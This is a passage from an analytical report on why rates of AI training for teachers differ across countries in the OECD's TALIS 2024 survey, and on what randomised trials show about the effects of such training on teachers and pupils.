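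A reform of initial teacher training also takes effect in 2026. Most teachers' unions have criticised it, fearing it will lower the quality of training. Because the reform applies to trainees, it will change the AI training rate only slowly.

### Japan's guidelines and pilot schools

Japan's education ministry responded to ChatGPT earlier than most, publishing provisional guidelines on generative AI in schools in July 2023. The guidelines recommended trying the technology in a limited number of schools first, and teaching pupils about its weaknesses before they used it freely. They were more encouraging about using AI for teachers' paperwork, which the ministry wanted schools to try.

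About 50 pilot schools took part in the first year. Even if all were lower secondary schools, they made up only about 0.5% of the roughly 10,000 in the country. Their teachers had only about eight months between the guidelines and the end of the survey to share what they learned.

This caution is easy to defend, because a pilot lets a ministry find problems before it trains everyone. Korea, by contrast, began training teachers to use textbooks that were still unfinished. The drawback of a pilot is that a survey taken while it is running will show a low training rate. Japan also answered TALIS at least four months before Korea. If AI training was spreading by two percentage points a month, as in the earlier example, four months would account for 8 points of the gap between the two countries' rates.

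MEXT reports that 17.4% of Japanese lower secondary teachers and 16.0% of primary teachers in TALIS had used AI in the past year, compared with international averages of about 36% and 37%. Of the 83% of lower secondary teachers who had not used it, 88% said they lacked the knowledge and skills. That is about 73% of all lower secondary teachers, a larger share than in France.

In Japan, 73% of lower secondary teachers agreed that AI helps to automate administrative tasks, compared with an OECD average of 45%. They were also more likely than average to worry that it would reinforce pupils' biases (51% against 43%). Teachers who see both a use and a risk in AI seem to be good candidates for training.

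### Why Japanese teachers can't find the time

Full-time lower secondary teachers in Japan work 55.1 hours a week, the most in the survey and over 16 hours more than in France. Their working week is four hours shorter than in 2018, mainly because they spend less time on extracurricular activities and administration.

Some of the time saved seems to have gone into training. Weekly time spent on professional learning rose by about two hours, and several obstacles became less common:

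| Barrier to training, lower secondary teachers in Japan | 2018 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| No time because of other commitments | 67% | 86% |
| Clashes with the work schedule | 87% | 75% |
| Too expensive | 61% | 37% |
| No suitable training on offer | 38% | 14% |

The first row is harder to interpret than the others because the question changed. In 2018 it covered a lack of time due to family responsibilities, and in 2024 it covered other commitments or responsibilities in general. The broader wording may explain some of the rise from 67% to 86%. But the 2024 figure is far above the OECD average of 63%, so lack of time is a serious obstacle whether or not it has become more common since 2018.

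Only 14% of Japanese teachers said that no suitable training was on offer, while 56% of French teachers cited a lack of relevant courses. A better catalogue of AI courses might attract more teachers in France, but it would do little in Japan, where teachers already lack the time to take the courses available.

A lack of equipment may also hold them back. According to the OECD, 65% of teachers who had not used AI said their school lacked the infrastructure for it. Yet the share of teachers whose principals say poor digital resources hinder good teaching has fallen by about 20 percentage points since 2018, to well below the international average. Both findings can be true, because a school can have a tablet for every pupil but no chatbot that its teachers are allowed to use.

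Education International's *Japan* (2025) describes a symposium on the TALIS results that the Japan Teachers' Union held in November 2025. David Edwards, Education International's general secretary, called the condition of Japan's teachers critical, citing long hours, class sizes and "reform fatigue". The survey gives some support to the claim of reform fatigue. In Japan, 37% of teachers said their school had too many initiatives for change, compared with 31% across the OECD, and a compulsory AI course would add another initiative.

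The ministry issued a second version of its guidelines in December 2024, nine months after the survey. The new version dropped the word "provisional" and gave separate advice to teachers, to those planning pupils' use of AI, and to local education boards. The boards organise much of teachers' training, so how soon the ministry's advice reaches teachers depends on how quickly the boards act on it. AI could eventually save teachers some time by taking over paperwork, but they first need time to learn to use it.

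### What American teachers report

The United States has no national training programme comparable to Korea's. About 13,000 school districts decide what training to offer, under rules that differ by state. Some teachers also pay for training themselves. Nathan Peterson, a history teacher in Hawaii whose account appears in the TALIS report, dislikes having to pay for his own professional development.

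TALIS covers American teachers of grades 7 to 9, according to the National Center for Education Statistics' *Supporting Statement Part B* (2022). The trade newspaper Education Week surveys teachers of all grades and has done so more often, so its figures show how training has spread:

| When teachers answered | Had some AI training |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 13% |
| Spring 2024 | about 30% |
| October 2024 | 42% |
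| Autumn 2025 | 50% |
| Early 2026 | 58% |

Education Week (2025) gives the figure for spring 2024. *Teacher AI Training Is Rising Fast* (Langreo, 2025) gives those for 2023 to autumn 2025, and *More Schools Are Providing AI Training for Teachers. Is It Any Good?* (Heubeck, 2026) gives the latest.

The newspaper's figure for spring 2024 was about ten percentage points below the TALIS rate for the United States. The two results are consistent because only the newspaper surveyed primary teachers, who tend to report less AI training. TALIS also counts learning that teachers organise themselves, which some teachers may not have considered training when the newspaper asked.

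The surveys were fairly small, with 693 respondents in autumn 2025 and 651 teachers in early 2026. Even if all 693 respondents were teachers, the margin of error for the change between the surveys would be about 5 points, so the 8-point rise is probably real but could be much smaller or larger.

The share of teachers with more than one training session also rose, from 19% in autumn 2025 to 31% in early 2026. Over the same period, the share reporting several sessions rose from 14% to 22%, and the share reporting ongoing training rose from 5% to 9%. The share with only one session must have fallen slightly, from about 31% to 27%. The TALIS rate would not show this kind of progress.

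Many schools begin AI training with ways to save time. Anthony Salutari Jr., a high school principal in Connecticut, told Heubeck that staff first learned to use AI for lesson plans, scheduling and emails to parents, and that moving on to using it in teaching had been harder. In early 2026, 13% of teachers were not at all eager to learn about integrating AI into their teaching, and another 24% were only slightly eager.

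### Richer and poorer districts

RAND, a research organisation, first surveyed school districts on the subject in autumn 2023. The survey covered 231 districts and included interviews with 11 of their leaders, according to RAND's *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools in K–12 Classrooms*. The leaders were more concerned with getting teachers to use AI than with limiting its use, according to *Teachers slow to embrace AI*, an article from the California School Boards Association.

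At that point 23% of districts had trained teachers in AI. A year later, in a survey of about 300 districts, 48% had. MeriTalk reports that another 26% planned to do so by the end of the 2024–25 school year, which would bring the total to 74%.

Districts had fallen short of their plans before. In autumn 2023, 23% had trained teachers in AI, and districts expected the share to reach 60% by summer 2024. It was only 48% in autumn 2024, so they had achieved about two-thirds of the planned increase. If they did the same the following year, the share in autumn 2025 would be about 65% instead of the planned 74%.

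In autumn 2024, 67% of low-poverty US districts had provided AI training for teachers, compared with 39% of high-poverty districts, according to K-12 Dive. RAND expected the gap to persist because it also appeared in districts' plans for the following year. Better-off districts had also been ahead in 2023.

RAND's figures, however, are shares of districts and don't show how many teachers were trained. RAND weights its results to represent all districts, so one with 50 teachers counts as much as one with 5,000, and a district counts as having trained teachers even if only some attended. For example, training might reach 80% of teachers in each low-poverty district that offers it and 40% in each high-poverty district that offers it. If districts in each group were all the same size, 54% of teachers in low-poverty districts and 16% in high-poverty districts would then be trained, a wider gap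 than the one between the shares of districts offering training. If poorer districts reached more of their teachers, the gap would be narrower.

Pupils in poorer districts are less likely to have a tutor or parent who can show them how to use a chatbot without letting it do their work. Their teachers are also less likely to have had AI training that would help.

### The federal order of 2025

In April 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order on AI in schools. It called for comprehensive AI training for educators and directed the government to prioritize such training when awarding discretionary grants, which federal agencies award by choice rather than by a fixed formula.

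The order came a year after the survey, so it could not have affected the TALIS rate. Its effect on later training is hard to separate from the earlier rise in the share of teachers with training, which more than tripled between 2023 and October 2024.

The US policy also offers districts grants rather than requiring them to train teachers. Districts have to decide to apply and write a good proposal, and larger or richer ones often have staff to do this. Unless the grants favour poor districts, they could widen the gap that RAND found. Pat Yongpradit of the non-profit Code.org told Langreo that training needs to become part of the normal system, with paid time for teachers who are hesitant or busy. One-off grants are not well suited to funding such continuing training.

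### A union academy paid for by AI companies

Technology companies also fund training. In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers, one of the two large national teachers' unions, announced a National Academy for AI Instruction with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. It aims to train 400,000 educators over five years, about one in ten American teachers. That is less than $60 per person, enough for workshops and online courses but not for much coaching in schools.

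Critics object that these companies sell the products teachers will learn about. A teacher who learns to plan lessons with one company's chatbot will probably keep using it and may recommend it to colleagues and pupils. Company money could also influence a course without anyone promoting a product, for example if the trainers spend far more time on how to use AI than on when not to use it.

The union replies that it sets the terms of the training. Its own educators design and lead the courses, and it owns the materials. The courses cover safety, privacy and tools from several companies. The union also argues that teachers will have more influence over AI in schools if they take part early.

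These conditions address the most obvious danger, a sales pitch presented as a course. They do less to prevent a subtler one, that the training will favor using AI in general. The three AI companies may compete over which chatbot teachers use, but they all benefit if teachers use one, and the union will need their money again if it wants to continue the training after five years. An outside review could check how much time the course materials give to reasons for not using AI.

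A poor district that turns down company-funded training may get no training. That is a reason to accept the money with conditions, but also a reason for public funding, because the districts with the least choice are the most exposed to any bias in the courses.

### Central and local control

Central control has not been enough to give France a high rate of AI training among teachers. The ministry can write a framework for the whole country, but teachers still need time for courses and a reason to think them worthwhile. Japan's ministry also sets national guidelines, and Japanese teachers seem willing enough, but their working week leaves them little time for anything new.

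Under local control, the United States trained a share of its teachers in AI close to the OECD average without a national programme. Districts that wanted to train teachers could start in 2023 without waiting for the federal government. Districts with less money or fewer staff started later, and no one was responsible for helping them catch up.

No French survey comparable to RAND's compares training in richer and poorer areas, so there is no basis for concluding that France trains its teachers more equally than the United States. With a national rate of 9%, a large gap is hardly possible. Even if all the training had gone to one half of the teachers, only 18% of that half would be trained. Differences between French schools could grow as training spreads, and the ministry would need to measure training by region and by school intake to detect them.

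## What explains the differences between countries

In October 2025, the OECD ranked countries by AI training. By March 2026, it was suggesting why they differ and giving governments much of the credit. When Burke presented the survey results on 7 October 2025, the slide ranking systems by training rate was headed "Education systems offer different levels of guidance". The heading implies that education systems provide the training, but TALIS also counts what teachers learn on their own.

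That month Schleicher, the OECD's education director, put less weight on guidance in *TALIS 2024 Insights and Interpretations* (2025). He noted that a quarter of teachers who used AI marked pupils' work with it, in most cases without formal policies or consistent training.

Teachers use AI more in countries where more of them train in it, according to the OECD's *Reimagining Teaching in an Accelerating World* (2026), the background report for a March 2026 summit of education ministers and union leaders in Estonia. The report takes this as a sign that public policy can do a lot to help teachers feel prepared. On 23 March, Schleicher showed the relationship on a chart headed "Teachers who learn more about AI use more AI". Education International also sees a strong relationship, and infers that teachers are using AI with guidance from their education systems rather than independently.

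### How closely training and use go together

Schleicher's chart has one point per country and gives R² = 0.6956. R² measures how much better someone could guess each country's AI use rate by knowing its AI training rate. Without the training rates, the best guess for every country would be the average. With them, one can draw the straight line that fits the points best and read each guess off the line. R² compares the errors:

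R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors with the line) / (sum of squared errors with the average).

R² is 0 if the line is no help and 1 if every country lies exactly on it. Here it is 0.6956, so the line removes about 70% of the squared error. The square root of R² is the correlation coefficient, about 0.83, which is high for survey data on whole countries. A coefficient of 0 means no straight-line relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

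The slides don't give the equation of the line. A rough substitute is a line from France (9% trained, 14% using AI) to Singapore (76% and 75%). It rises by 61 points of use over 67 points of training, or 0.91 per point:

predicted AI use rate = 5.8 + 0.91 × AI training rate.

| System | AI training rate | Predicted use | Actual use | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD average | 38% | 40% | 36% | 4 points below |
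| United States | about 40% | about 42% | at least 43% | about 1 point above, or more |
| Kazakhstan | over 60% | over 60% | 59% | at least 1 point below |
| Korea | over 60% | over 60% | 43% | at least 17 points below |
| New Zealand | about 40% to 60% | about 42% to 60% | 69% | about 9 to 27 points above |

New Zealand's range comes from Burke's ranking, where it is 16th for training, above the United States but below the four countries that exceeded 60%. The figure for AI use in the United States is a minimum, because the OECD ranks the country just above Korea.

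The slides rank 54 systems on both measures, which makes a second check possible. A rank correlation compares only the order of the systems, so a few extreme countries affect it less. For each system, take the difference d between its two places, square it, and add up the squares. The total is 5,284, which gives

1 − (6 × 5,284) / (54 × (54² − 1)) ≈ 0.80.

The relationship therefore doesn't depend on France and Singapore alone, though it has large exceptions. Slovenia ranked 8th for training but 37th for use, a bigger gap than Korea's (3rd and 25th). Denmark ranked 51st for training but 33rd for use.

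### New Zealand's untrained users

New Zealand had the third-highest rate of AI use in the survey, according to School News' *New Zealand teachers use AI more than most OECD countries*. Of its teachers who used AI, 75% used it to generate lesson plans, but only 14% used it to mark work, compared with 26% internationally. These figures are less certain because the response rate was low, and teachers interested in AI may have been more likely to respond. Another survey at about the same time found that around half of primary teachers used AI frequently, but its respondents were volunteers, so it could have the same bias.

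No more than 60% of New Zealand's teachers had AI training, but 69% used AI, so at least 9% used it without any training in the past year. Education International concludes that teachers don't use AI independently, which can't be right for that 9% and is doubtful for many other teachers. Across the OECD, 36% used AI and 38% had training. Based on these averages alone, the two groups might not overlap at all.

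### Why the link doesn't show that training leads to use

Some teachers may use AI before they train in it. A teacher who tries a chatbot in September and finds it useful may sign up for a course in November. TALIS covers training and use over the same 12 months but doesn't record which came first. A teacher who watches videos on planning lessons with AI, and then plans lessons that way, could count as both trained and a user within a weekend.

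Other factors may also raise both the share of teachers trained in AI and the share who use it. One possibility is the survey date, because Singapore and Korea answered later than most systems, giving their teachers more time to take a course and to try AI. Another is teachers' attitudes. Chapter 1 of the TALIS report finds that, in every system, teachers who see more benefits in digital tools tend to use them more with the whole class, even after adjusting for age, gender and school location. Such teachers may well be more willing to take AI courses.

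The age of the workforce can't explain much of the difference between countries. On average, the share of teachers trained in AI was only 3 percentage points higher among new teachers than among experienced ones, so even replacing every experienced teacher with a new one would barely change a country's rate.

A pattern across countries also may not hold among the teachers within them. Suppose that in one country 20% of teachers have had training, and 20% of trained teachers and 20% of untrained teachers use AI. In another, 70% have had training, and 70% of each group use AI. A chart of the two countries would show training and use rising together, but trained teachers would be no more likely than untrained ones to use AI in either country.

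National totals don't show whether the teachers trained in AI are the ones using it. In Singapore, 76% of teachers were trained and 75% used AI, so between 51% and 75% must have done both. If 51% did both, about two-thirds of trained teachers used AI, and so did every untrained teacher. If 75% did both, almost every trained teacher used it and no untrained teacher did. The true figure is probably somewhere between, but Schleicher's heading, which is about teachers, would be false at 51% and true at 75%.

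Settling this question requires data on individual teachers. Chapter 4 of the TALIS report includes several analyses of such data, but its only result on AI training is about teachers' need for more of it. In about half of the education systems, teachers with AI training were less likely to report a high need for more. In eight systems they were more likely to, perhaps because the training was poor or made them aware of what they didn't know.

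For other topics, the chapter does connect training with what teachers say they can do. Training in pupils' social and emotional learning doubles the odds, on average, that teachers say they can help pupils manage their emotions. Training in classroom management raises by 50% the odds that they say they can manage behaviour. Using the same method with AI use as the outcome would directly test the claim in Schleicher's heading. The study of Korean primary teachers described earlier found more AI users among those with training, but it covers only one country and can't show whether the training or the AI use came first.

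Schleicher makes the same point about classroom freedom. Teachers who have more of it tend to be more confident, but he warns that the survey shows only a correlation, and that confidence may lead teachers to act more freely. The summit report doesn't repeat this warning when it moves from AI training to public policy.

### National AI programmes

Even if training leads teachers to use AI, that wouldn't explain why 76% of teachers had AI training in one country and 9% in another. The summit report's remark about public policy suggests that governments made the difference. That explanation fits Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which the OECD's summary of the TALIS results describes as leading the way in embracing AI while protecting pupils. Both adopted national AI strategies well before the survey. Korea also had a strategy, and was training teachers for its AI textbooks during the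 survey.

If national programmes were the main cause of the differences, training rates should be high in countries whose programmes reached teachers before the survey and low elsewhere. The high rate among Korea's primary teachers suggests that Korea fits this pattern well. Kazakhstan fits less well because its teachers' summit on AI came just too late for the survey.

New Zealand is a clearer exception. It was the last OECD country to publish a national AI strategy, in July 2025, and School News reports that the strategy does not cover education. Yet the country ranked 16th of 54 for AI training. The United States had no national training programme either and ranked 21st.

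Some countries had national projects but low rates. The Netherlands set up a national laboratory where teachers, researchers and companies jointly design AI tools for schools, but it ranked 38th. France and Italy took part in AI4T, the European trial of an AI course for teachers, and ranked 54th and 43rd, although Slovenia, which also took part, ranked 8th. These projects were useful for developing tools or testing a course, but they weren't designed to train most of a country's teachers within a year.

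In his May 2026 slides, *Using Generative AI in Education*, the OECD economist Vincent-Lancrin (2026) notes that many countries leave responsibility for teachers' digital skills to lower levels of government, so national policy may have had little direct effect in many places. He recommends stronger digital training for both trainee and working teachers, as well as support through the curriculum, innovation projects and online communities.

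High training rates may also lead to programmes, because a government may find one easier to launch when many teachers have already had some training. Estonia's AI Leap, one of Vincent-Lancrin's examples, gives upper secondary pupils and their teachers access to AI tools and trains the teachers. It began after the survey, in which Estonia already ranked 18th for AI training.

National programmes are a good explanation for Korea's figure and a plausible one for Singapore's, but a poor one for the ranking as a whole.

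### Demand from teachers and the public

Teachers may also have sought out training themselves. ChatGPT was free and well known, so a teacher who wanted to learn about it didn't have to wait for a ministry. New Zealand best supports this explanation, since its teachers took up AI without a national plan. School News also reports strong demand for AI training among the country's primary teachers, many of whom used free and less capable versions of the tools. David Coblentz, who wrote the primary school survey, still says teachers need central policy and guidance on safe and ethical use.

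If demand drove training, rates should be high where teachers think well of AI, and to some extent they are:

| System | Teachers who agree that AI helps with lesson plans | Place for AI training, out of 54 |
|---|---|---|
| Viet Nam | 91% | 9 |
| United Arab Emirates | 87% | 2 |
| Denmark | 31% | 51 |
| Finland | 31% | 30 |
| France | 18% | 54 |

However, teachers gave these opinions after any training they had. A good course could easily persuade someone that AI helps with lesson plans, so the table would look much the same if training had created the enthusiasm.

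The share of teachers reporting a high need for AI training doesn't predict the share who have been trained, although it seems a more direct measure of demand. More than half of teachers reported a high need in Costa Rica (27th for AI training), Morocco (52nd) and Shanghai (6th). Under 20% did so in the Flemish Community of Belgium (34th), Estonia (18th), Italy (43rd), the Netherlands (38th), North Macedonia (29th) and Slovenia (8th). The average rank in both groups is about 28th, almost exactly the middle of the ranking.

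This measure also has a weakness, because training can satisfy the need it records. Slovenia may have had few teachers reporting a high need because so many had already taken a course. In Morocco, slightly more than half of all teachers reported a high need and had received no AI training, so earlier training can't explain their answers. Even that much demand did not produce training by itself, because someone also had to offer courses that teachers could attend and afford.

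Opposition to AI could have held training back, but it is less widespread than the OECD's wording suggests. According to the summit report, roughly half of teachers oppose any use of AI in teaching, though the report's chart shows that this result covers only teachers who had not used AI. Education International puts the share at 48% of non-users. Non-users make up 64% of teachers, so this is about 31% of all teachers, not counting any users who also oppose it.

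There is much less evidence about public opinion, since TALIS doesn't survey parents. Schleicher mentions surveys in which nearly two-thirds of adults oppose the use of technology for marking, but doesn't compare countries. Public enthusiasm may have encouraged schools in the United Arab Emirates, for example, to train their teachers, but these sources can't show that it did.

### Systems that already trained their teachers a lot

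The Singapore Ministry of Education offers a different explanation for its own country, saying that teachers have been quick to adopt AI and have benefited from strong preparation and professional development. If this explanation applies more generally, AI spread through the training teachers were already doing. Countries with a lot of training on other topics, even topics unrelated to technology, should then also have high rates of AI training.

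Chapter 4 of the TALIS report names the education systems at the top and bottom on several measures of training. That is enough for a rough test against Burke's ranking, but not for a rank correlation. The OECD doesn't make this comparison.

| Systems where, according to TALIS | Their places for AI training, out of 54 |
|---|---|
| Teachers did 6 to 7.3 types of training activity | 2, 4, 5, 6, 9, 20, 23 |
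| Teachers did fewer than 3 types | 30, 53, 54 |
| 100% of teachers did some training | 1, 6, 7, 9, 16, 20, 23, 24 |
| Over 80% had training in social and emotional learning | 2, 4, 5, 6, 9, 10, 13, 17, 23 |
| Only about 20% had such training | 53, 54 |
| Digital training rose by 25 to 36 points from 2018 to 2024 | 11, 26, 33, 34, 44 |
| Digital training fell from 2018 to 2024 | 30, 39, 48, 54 |

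The results for social and emotional learning are the most informative. A course on helping pupils manage their feelings needn't involve AI, yet the nine systems with the most training of this kind are all in the top half for AI training. If the rankings were random, this would happen about once in 1,100 tries. That figure somewhat overstates the strength of the evidence, because several of the nine are neighbours with similar school systems, not independent cases. France and the French Community of Belgium have the least training in both social and emotional learning and AI.

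Growth in digital training since 2018 is a much weaker guide to a system's rank in AI training. The five systems with the largest increases (Brazil, Czechia, Portugal, Romania and the Flemish Community of Belgium) rank between 11th and 44th. A large increase may only reflect a low starting level, and systems that had already trained most of their teachers by 2018 had little room to grow. The four systems where digital training fell all rank in the bottom half, though Finland, which had the biggest fall, ranked 30th, just above the OECD average.

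The share of teachers who do any training is high everywhere, so it can't explain such large differences in AI training. Kosovo had the lowest share but still ranked 36th for AI training. The number of different training activities teachers do seems to matter more, as it did in Kazakhstan.

Of the explanations based on policy or demand, this one fits the ranking best. But it concerns the amount of training teachers do rather than its quality, so "strong" may be the wrong word for some of these systems. It also doesn't account for Singapore and Korea, which rank first and third for AI training but are not among the systems with the most types of activity or the most training in social and emotional learning.

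Korea's and Singapore's later survey dates explain only part of their high figures. Even if the share of trained teachers rose by two percentage points a month, as assumed earlier, four extra months would add only eight points, far too few to lift an average system above 60%. Both countries probably did something specific to AI. The obvious candidates are Korea's textbook programme and the AI tools that Singapore's ministry put on its national learning platform.

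### How teachers answer surveys

Teachers in some countries may be more likely to say they have been trained. The results for social and emotional learning would fit this explanation just as well, because a teacher who tends to answer yes will report more training on every topic. Viet Nam had the highest share of trained teachers in six of the eight topics on the OECD's chart. Its teachers may really train that much, or they may count more activities as training.

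In Uzbekistan, 85% of teachers who used AI said they marked pupils' work with it, compared with an OECD average of 26%. Schleicher calls the figure "astonishing" and sees it as fast take-up of a new technology. But many of these teachers may have been thinking of ordinary quiz software that scores answers automatically. If so, they probably defined AI just as broadly when they answered the question about training.

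The OECD warns about comparing countries, but users of its data don't always repeat the warning. *Teachers' Perceived Benefits and Risks of AI Across Fifty-Five Countries* (2026) draws on answers from 278,383 teachers and describes its weighted estimates as nationally representative. Weighting corrects for some kinds of teacher being more likely than others to be sampled, but not for differences in how people use the word "agree". The study also includes primary and upper secondary teachers in countries that surveyed them, so its national figures don't all describe the same kind of teacher. It wasn't designed to explain the training rates.

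If teachers in some countries tend to say yes to survey questions in general, they should also agree more with criticisms of AI. Burke's slides rank systems by the share of teachers who believe that AI amplifies biases, and the rank correlation with AI training is 0.39. This moderate correlation fits that explanation, but good training might equally teach people about bias. The results for individual countries are more informative. Viet Nam, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan all rank in the top nine for AI training but only 38th, 39th and 42nd for concern about bias. Their teachers don't agree with everything, although they may still prefer answers that make their schools look modern.

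Comparing teachers with other adults in the same country partly avoids this problem, because a national habit of saying yes to survey questions should affect both groups alike. In the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, teachers took part in more learning activities than other adults only in Austria, Croatia, Korea, Lithuania and Singapore. In Korea and Singapore, at least, a national habit of saying yes can't explain why teachers report more training than other adults.

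Korean teachers also rate themselves below average on most TALIS questions about their abilities. According to the OECD's country note, 54% say they can adapt their teaching to pupils' cultural diversity, compared with an average of 63%, and 47% say they can work with other professionals to teach pupils with special educational needs, compared with 72%. Generous answers may well have raised the AI training rates of some systems near the top, and TALIS can't show by how much. But Korea's teachers report one of the highest rates of AI training in the survey despite their low self-ratings.

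## Whether AI training changes teaching and learning

An AI training rate measures the share of teachers who have had some training, regardless of its effect. Training could make teachers more confident, lead them to use AI more, improve their teaching or help their pupils learn, and any of these can happen without the others. For example, a teacher might gain confidence from a course but never use a chatbot again, or might use one every day and produce less engaging worksheets.

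Randomised trials now give fairly good evidence on what teachers learn about AI and whether they use it, and a little evidence on the quality of their work. There is almost no evidence yet on whether training teachers in AI helps their pupils learn.

### What teachers learned in AI4T

AI4T, a European trial, included 963 volunteer teachers from 287 schools in France, Italy and Slovenia. Most taught mathematics or languages to pupils aged 15 to 17. The organisers chose about half the schools at random, and teachers there took the course in the 2022–23 school year. Teachers in the other schools got the materials only after the trial.

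Teachers worked through an online course and attended webinars, and those in France also met in person. The French version took 14.5 hours over three months. The Slovenian one took almost 25 hours over six weeks, including time spent on the trial's questionnaires.

*Comparative European Evaluation Report* (Paris, Labetoulle and colleagues, 2023) estimates the effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely teachers' scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.5 means the average trained teacher scores higher than about 69% of untrained ones. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

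| Effect of the AI4T course | France | Italy | Slovenia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers' rating of their own AI knowledge | 0.60* | 0.54* | 0.47* |
| True-or-false questions on how AI works | 0.32 | 0.38* | 0.45* |
| Belief that AI is useful in education | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Use of AI | 0.34 | 0.42* | 0.28 |
| Frequent use of AI (more than once a week) | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.19 |

Only the true-or-false questions tested teachers directly. The other rows are self-reported. The course clearly taught teachers something, though their ratings of their own knowledge rose a little more than their test results.

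There is less evidence that the training made teachers more confident. Their anxiety about AI, the trial's closest measure of confidence, did not fall significantly in any of the three countries. In interviews, though, some French teachers said they felt more confident talking to pupils about AI.

ChatGPT became famous during the trial, and teachers' belief in the usefulness of AI fell by 0.36 standard deviations in France and 0.44 in Slovenia, whether or not they took the course. Without a comparison group, the course would have appeared to make teachers more sceptical.

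### Whether trained teachers use AI more

Paris and colleagues report a significant effect on AI use only in Italy. But the estimates for the three countries are similar, and the trial was too small in each to measure the effect precisely. If the three courses had the same underlying effect, a better estimate is an average that gives more weight to the more precise results. Each country's weight is 1 divided by the square of its standard error:

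(29.9 × 0.342 + 47.6 × 0.417 + 48.2 × 0.279) / 125.7 ≈ 0.35.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.17 to 0.52, so the course probably increased use. The same method gives 0.22 for frequent use, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.43. Teachers seem to have tried AI more readily than they made it a habit, at least in the few months the trial covered.

The effect also depended on the subject. Among mathematics teachers, use rose significantly in all three countries, by 0.45 standard deviations in France, 0.78 in Italy and 0.38 in Slovenia. Among language teachers it rose by no more than 0.27, and never significantly. Language teachers in France told Paris and colleagues that the tools they had seen on the course needed a paid licence, or that their school did not allow them for data protection reasons. Mathematics teachers in France had free access to Kwyk, a program with self-marking exercises.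 The comparison group had it too, so access alone can't explain why the trained mathematics teachers used AI more. A course may do little for teachers who have nothing to practise with afterwards, as in Korea, where training came before the textbooks.

A larger trial in Peru gave teachers an AI tool along with training. *Reproducibility package for Not Faster, But Better* (Lopez, Glave and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which involved 1,269 teachers of sixth-grade pupils in 390 public schools in Lima. Teachers in 196 of the schools got a day of training, an AI licence and eight months of light follow-up. According to the trial's registered plan, *AI in the Classroom* (Lopez, Molina and Zarate, 2025), the training lasted eight hours and included practice in adapting lesson plans, designing assessments and writing to parents. Follow-up was through WhatsApp groups, some run by teachers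 and others by education supervisors.

AI use rose sharply. The researchers had weekly records from Microsoft Copilot, so they did not have to rely only on teachers' memories. But the licence came with the course, and some teachers would surely have used a free licence without training, so the trial can't show how much of the increase was due to the training.

### Whether AI saves teachers time

The most encouraging figures on time saved come from Estonia's AI Leap programme. In its first-year teacher survey, 794 of 828 respondents (96%) used AI at work, and the 723 who estimated the time it saved them reported an average of 1.8 hours a week. OpenAI used these figures in a November 2026 report, according to 박정환's *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a post on a Korean software developers' forum summarising the report and checking the company's claims against its sources. OpenAI supplies ChatGPT to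 the programme, so it has an interest in the result.

The respondents were probably keener on AI than their colleagues. According to Apolitical's *AI Leap*, about 4,900 teachers were in the programme's pilot year, so the 828 respondents were only about 17% of them. By March 2026, 71% of teachers had activated the premium ChatGPT and Gemini accounts they were given, compared with the 96% of respondents who used AI, although teachers could also use other tools.

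The average also leaves out the 105 respondents who gave no estimate. If none of them saved any time, the average for the whole group would be about 1.6 hours (723 × 1.8 / 828).

A bigger problem is that these teachers had to imagine how long the same week would have taken without AI. In Peru, the researchers compared how long teachers with and without the programme spent on their work. They found no time saved on any of the core tasks, and their estimates were precise enough to make a sizeable saving unlikely.

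The OECD's Outlook, however, cites a 31% reduction in the time that secondary science teachers in England spent planning lessons and resources, according to CareersNews' *Generative AI and Schools requirements*. AI may save time on some tasks in some schools, but teachers who check and rewrite its first draft may save much less than those who accept it. The promise of saved time is therefore a weak basis for a training programme, especially one that also teaches teachers to check AI's work.

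The Estonian figures can't show what the training achieved. Apolitical reports that the share of teachers using AI tools rose by 20 percentage points over the year. But the pilot covered all 154 of the country's upper secondary schools from the start, so there were no similar schools outside the programme to compare them with. Teachers also got new accounts in the same year as the training, and AI use was rising in many countries anyway. According to 박정환, OpenAI itself accepts that activated accounts, usage and satisfaction are not evidence of learning, and recommends independent evaluations that suppliers cannot veto.

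### Whether teachers do better work

In Peru, trained teachers wrote markedly better prompts, even when researchers scored them on criteria unrelated to the course. They were also better at catching weak answers from AI. Older teachers, who had started furthest behind, improved most. These results measure teachers' skills rather than their opinions of themselves, so they are some of the best evidence for AI training.

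The registered plan included classroom observations and pupils' test scores in mathematics and reading, but the findings that Lopez and colleagues summarised in July 2026 concern only teachers' skills, time and use of AI. These findings do not show whether teaching improved, since a teacher can write an excellent prompt and still teach a poor lesson with the result.

Microsoft's AI Economy Institute helped to fund the trial, according to Glave, Lopez and colleagues. The trial found that Microsoft's product saved no time, and this unfavourable result gives some reassurance about the researchers' independence.

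A trial in Turkey suggests what can go wrong when teachers get an AI tool without much help in using it. Sungu, Lira and Duckworth gave an AI assistant to randomly chosen teachers at a chain of private schools, while the others taught as usual (*Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*). The trial followed 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils for ten weeks in spring 2025, according to FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds*. The teachers mostly used the assistant to write lecture notes, assignments and exams. This trial is separate from the Turkish experiment in which pupils practised mathematics with chatbots.

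Their pupils' motivation fell by 0.11 standard deviations, a small effect based on the pupils' own ratings of how enjoyable, interesting and important the classes were. Scores in externally run exams did not change on average, but they fell among pupils whose teachers had been getting weaker results before the trial.

Sungu suspects that stronger teachers treat AI output as a first draft, while weaker teachers use it unchanged. This is a guess, because the researchers did not observe lessons or examine the materials. If it is right, the weaker teachers lacked the ability to catch poor output, a skill that improved in Peru. Sungu recommends training, safeguards and better software, but the trial did not test whether training would have prevented the harm. The comparison teachers were free to use other AI tools, so the results don't show how AI compares with no AI.

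### What pupils learn

The largest gain in pupils' results comes from a trial in Sierra Leone, described in Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), with 1,763 junior secondary pupils in 48 mathematics classrooms. Teachers were to use Google's chatbot, Gemini, in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks, a total of about 12 hours. Mathematics scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations. The reported p-value of 0.029 implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.03 to 0.49, so the true gain could be very small or very large. Google was testing its own product, and the trial compared lessons with and without Gemini rather than trained and untrained teachers.

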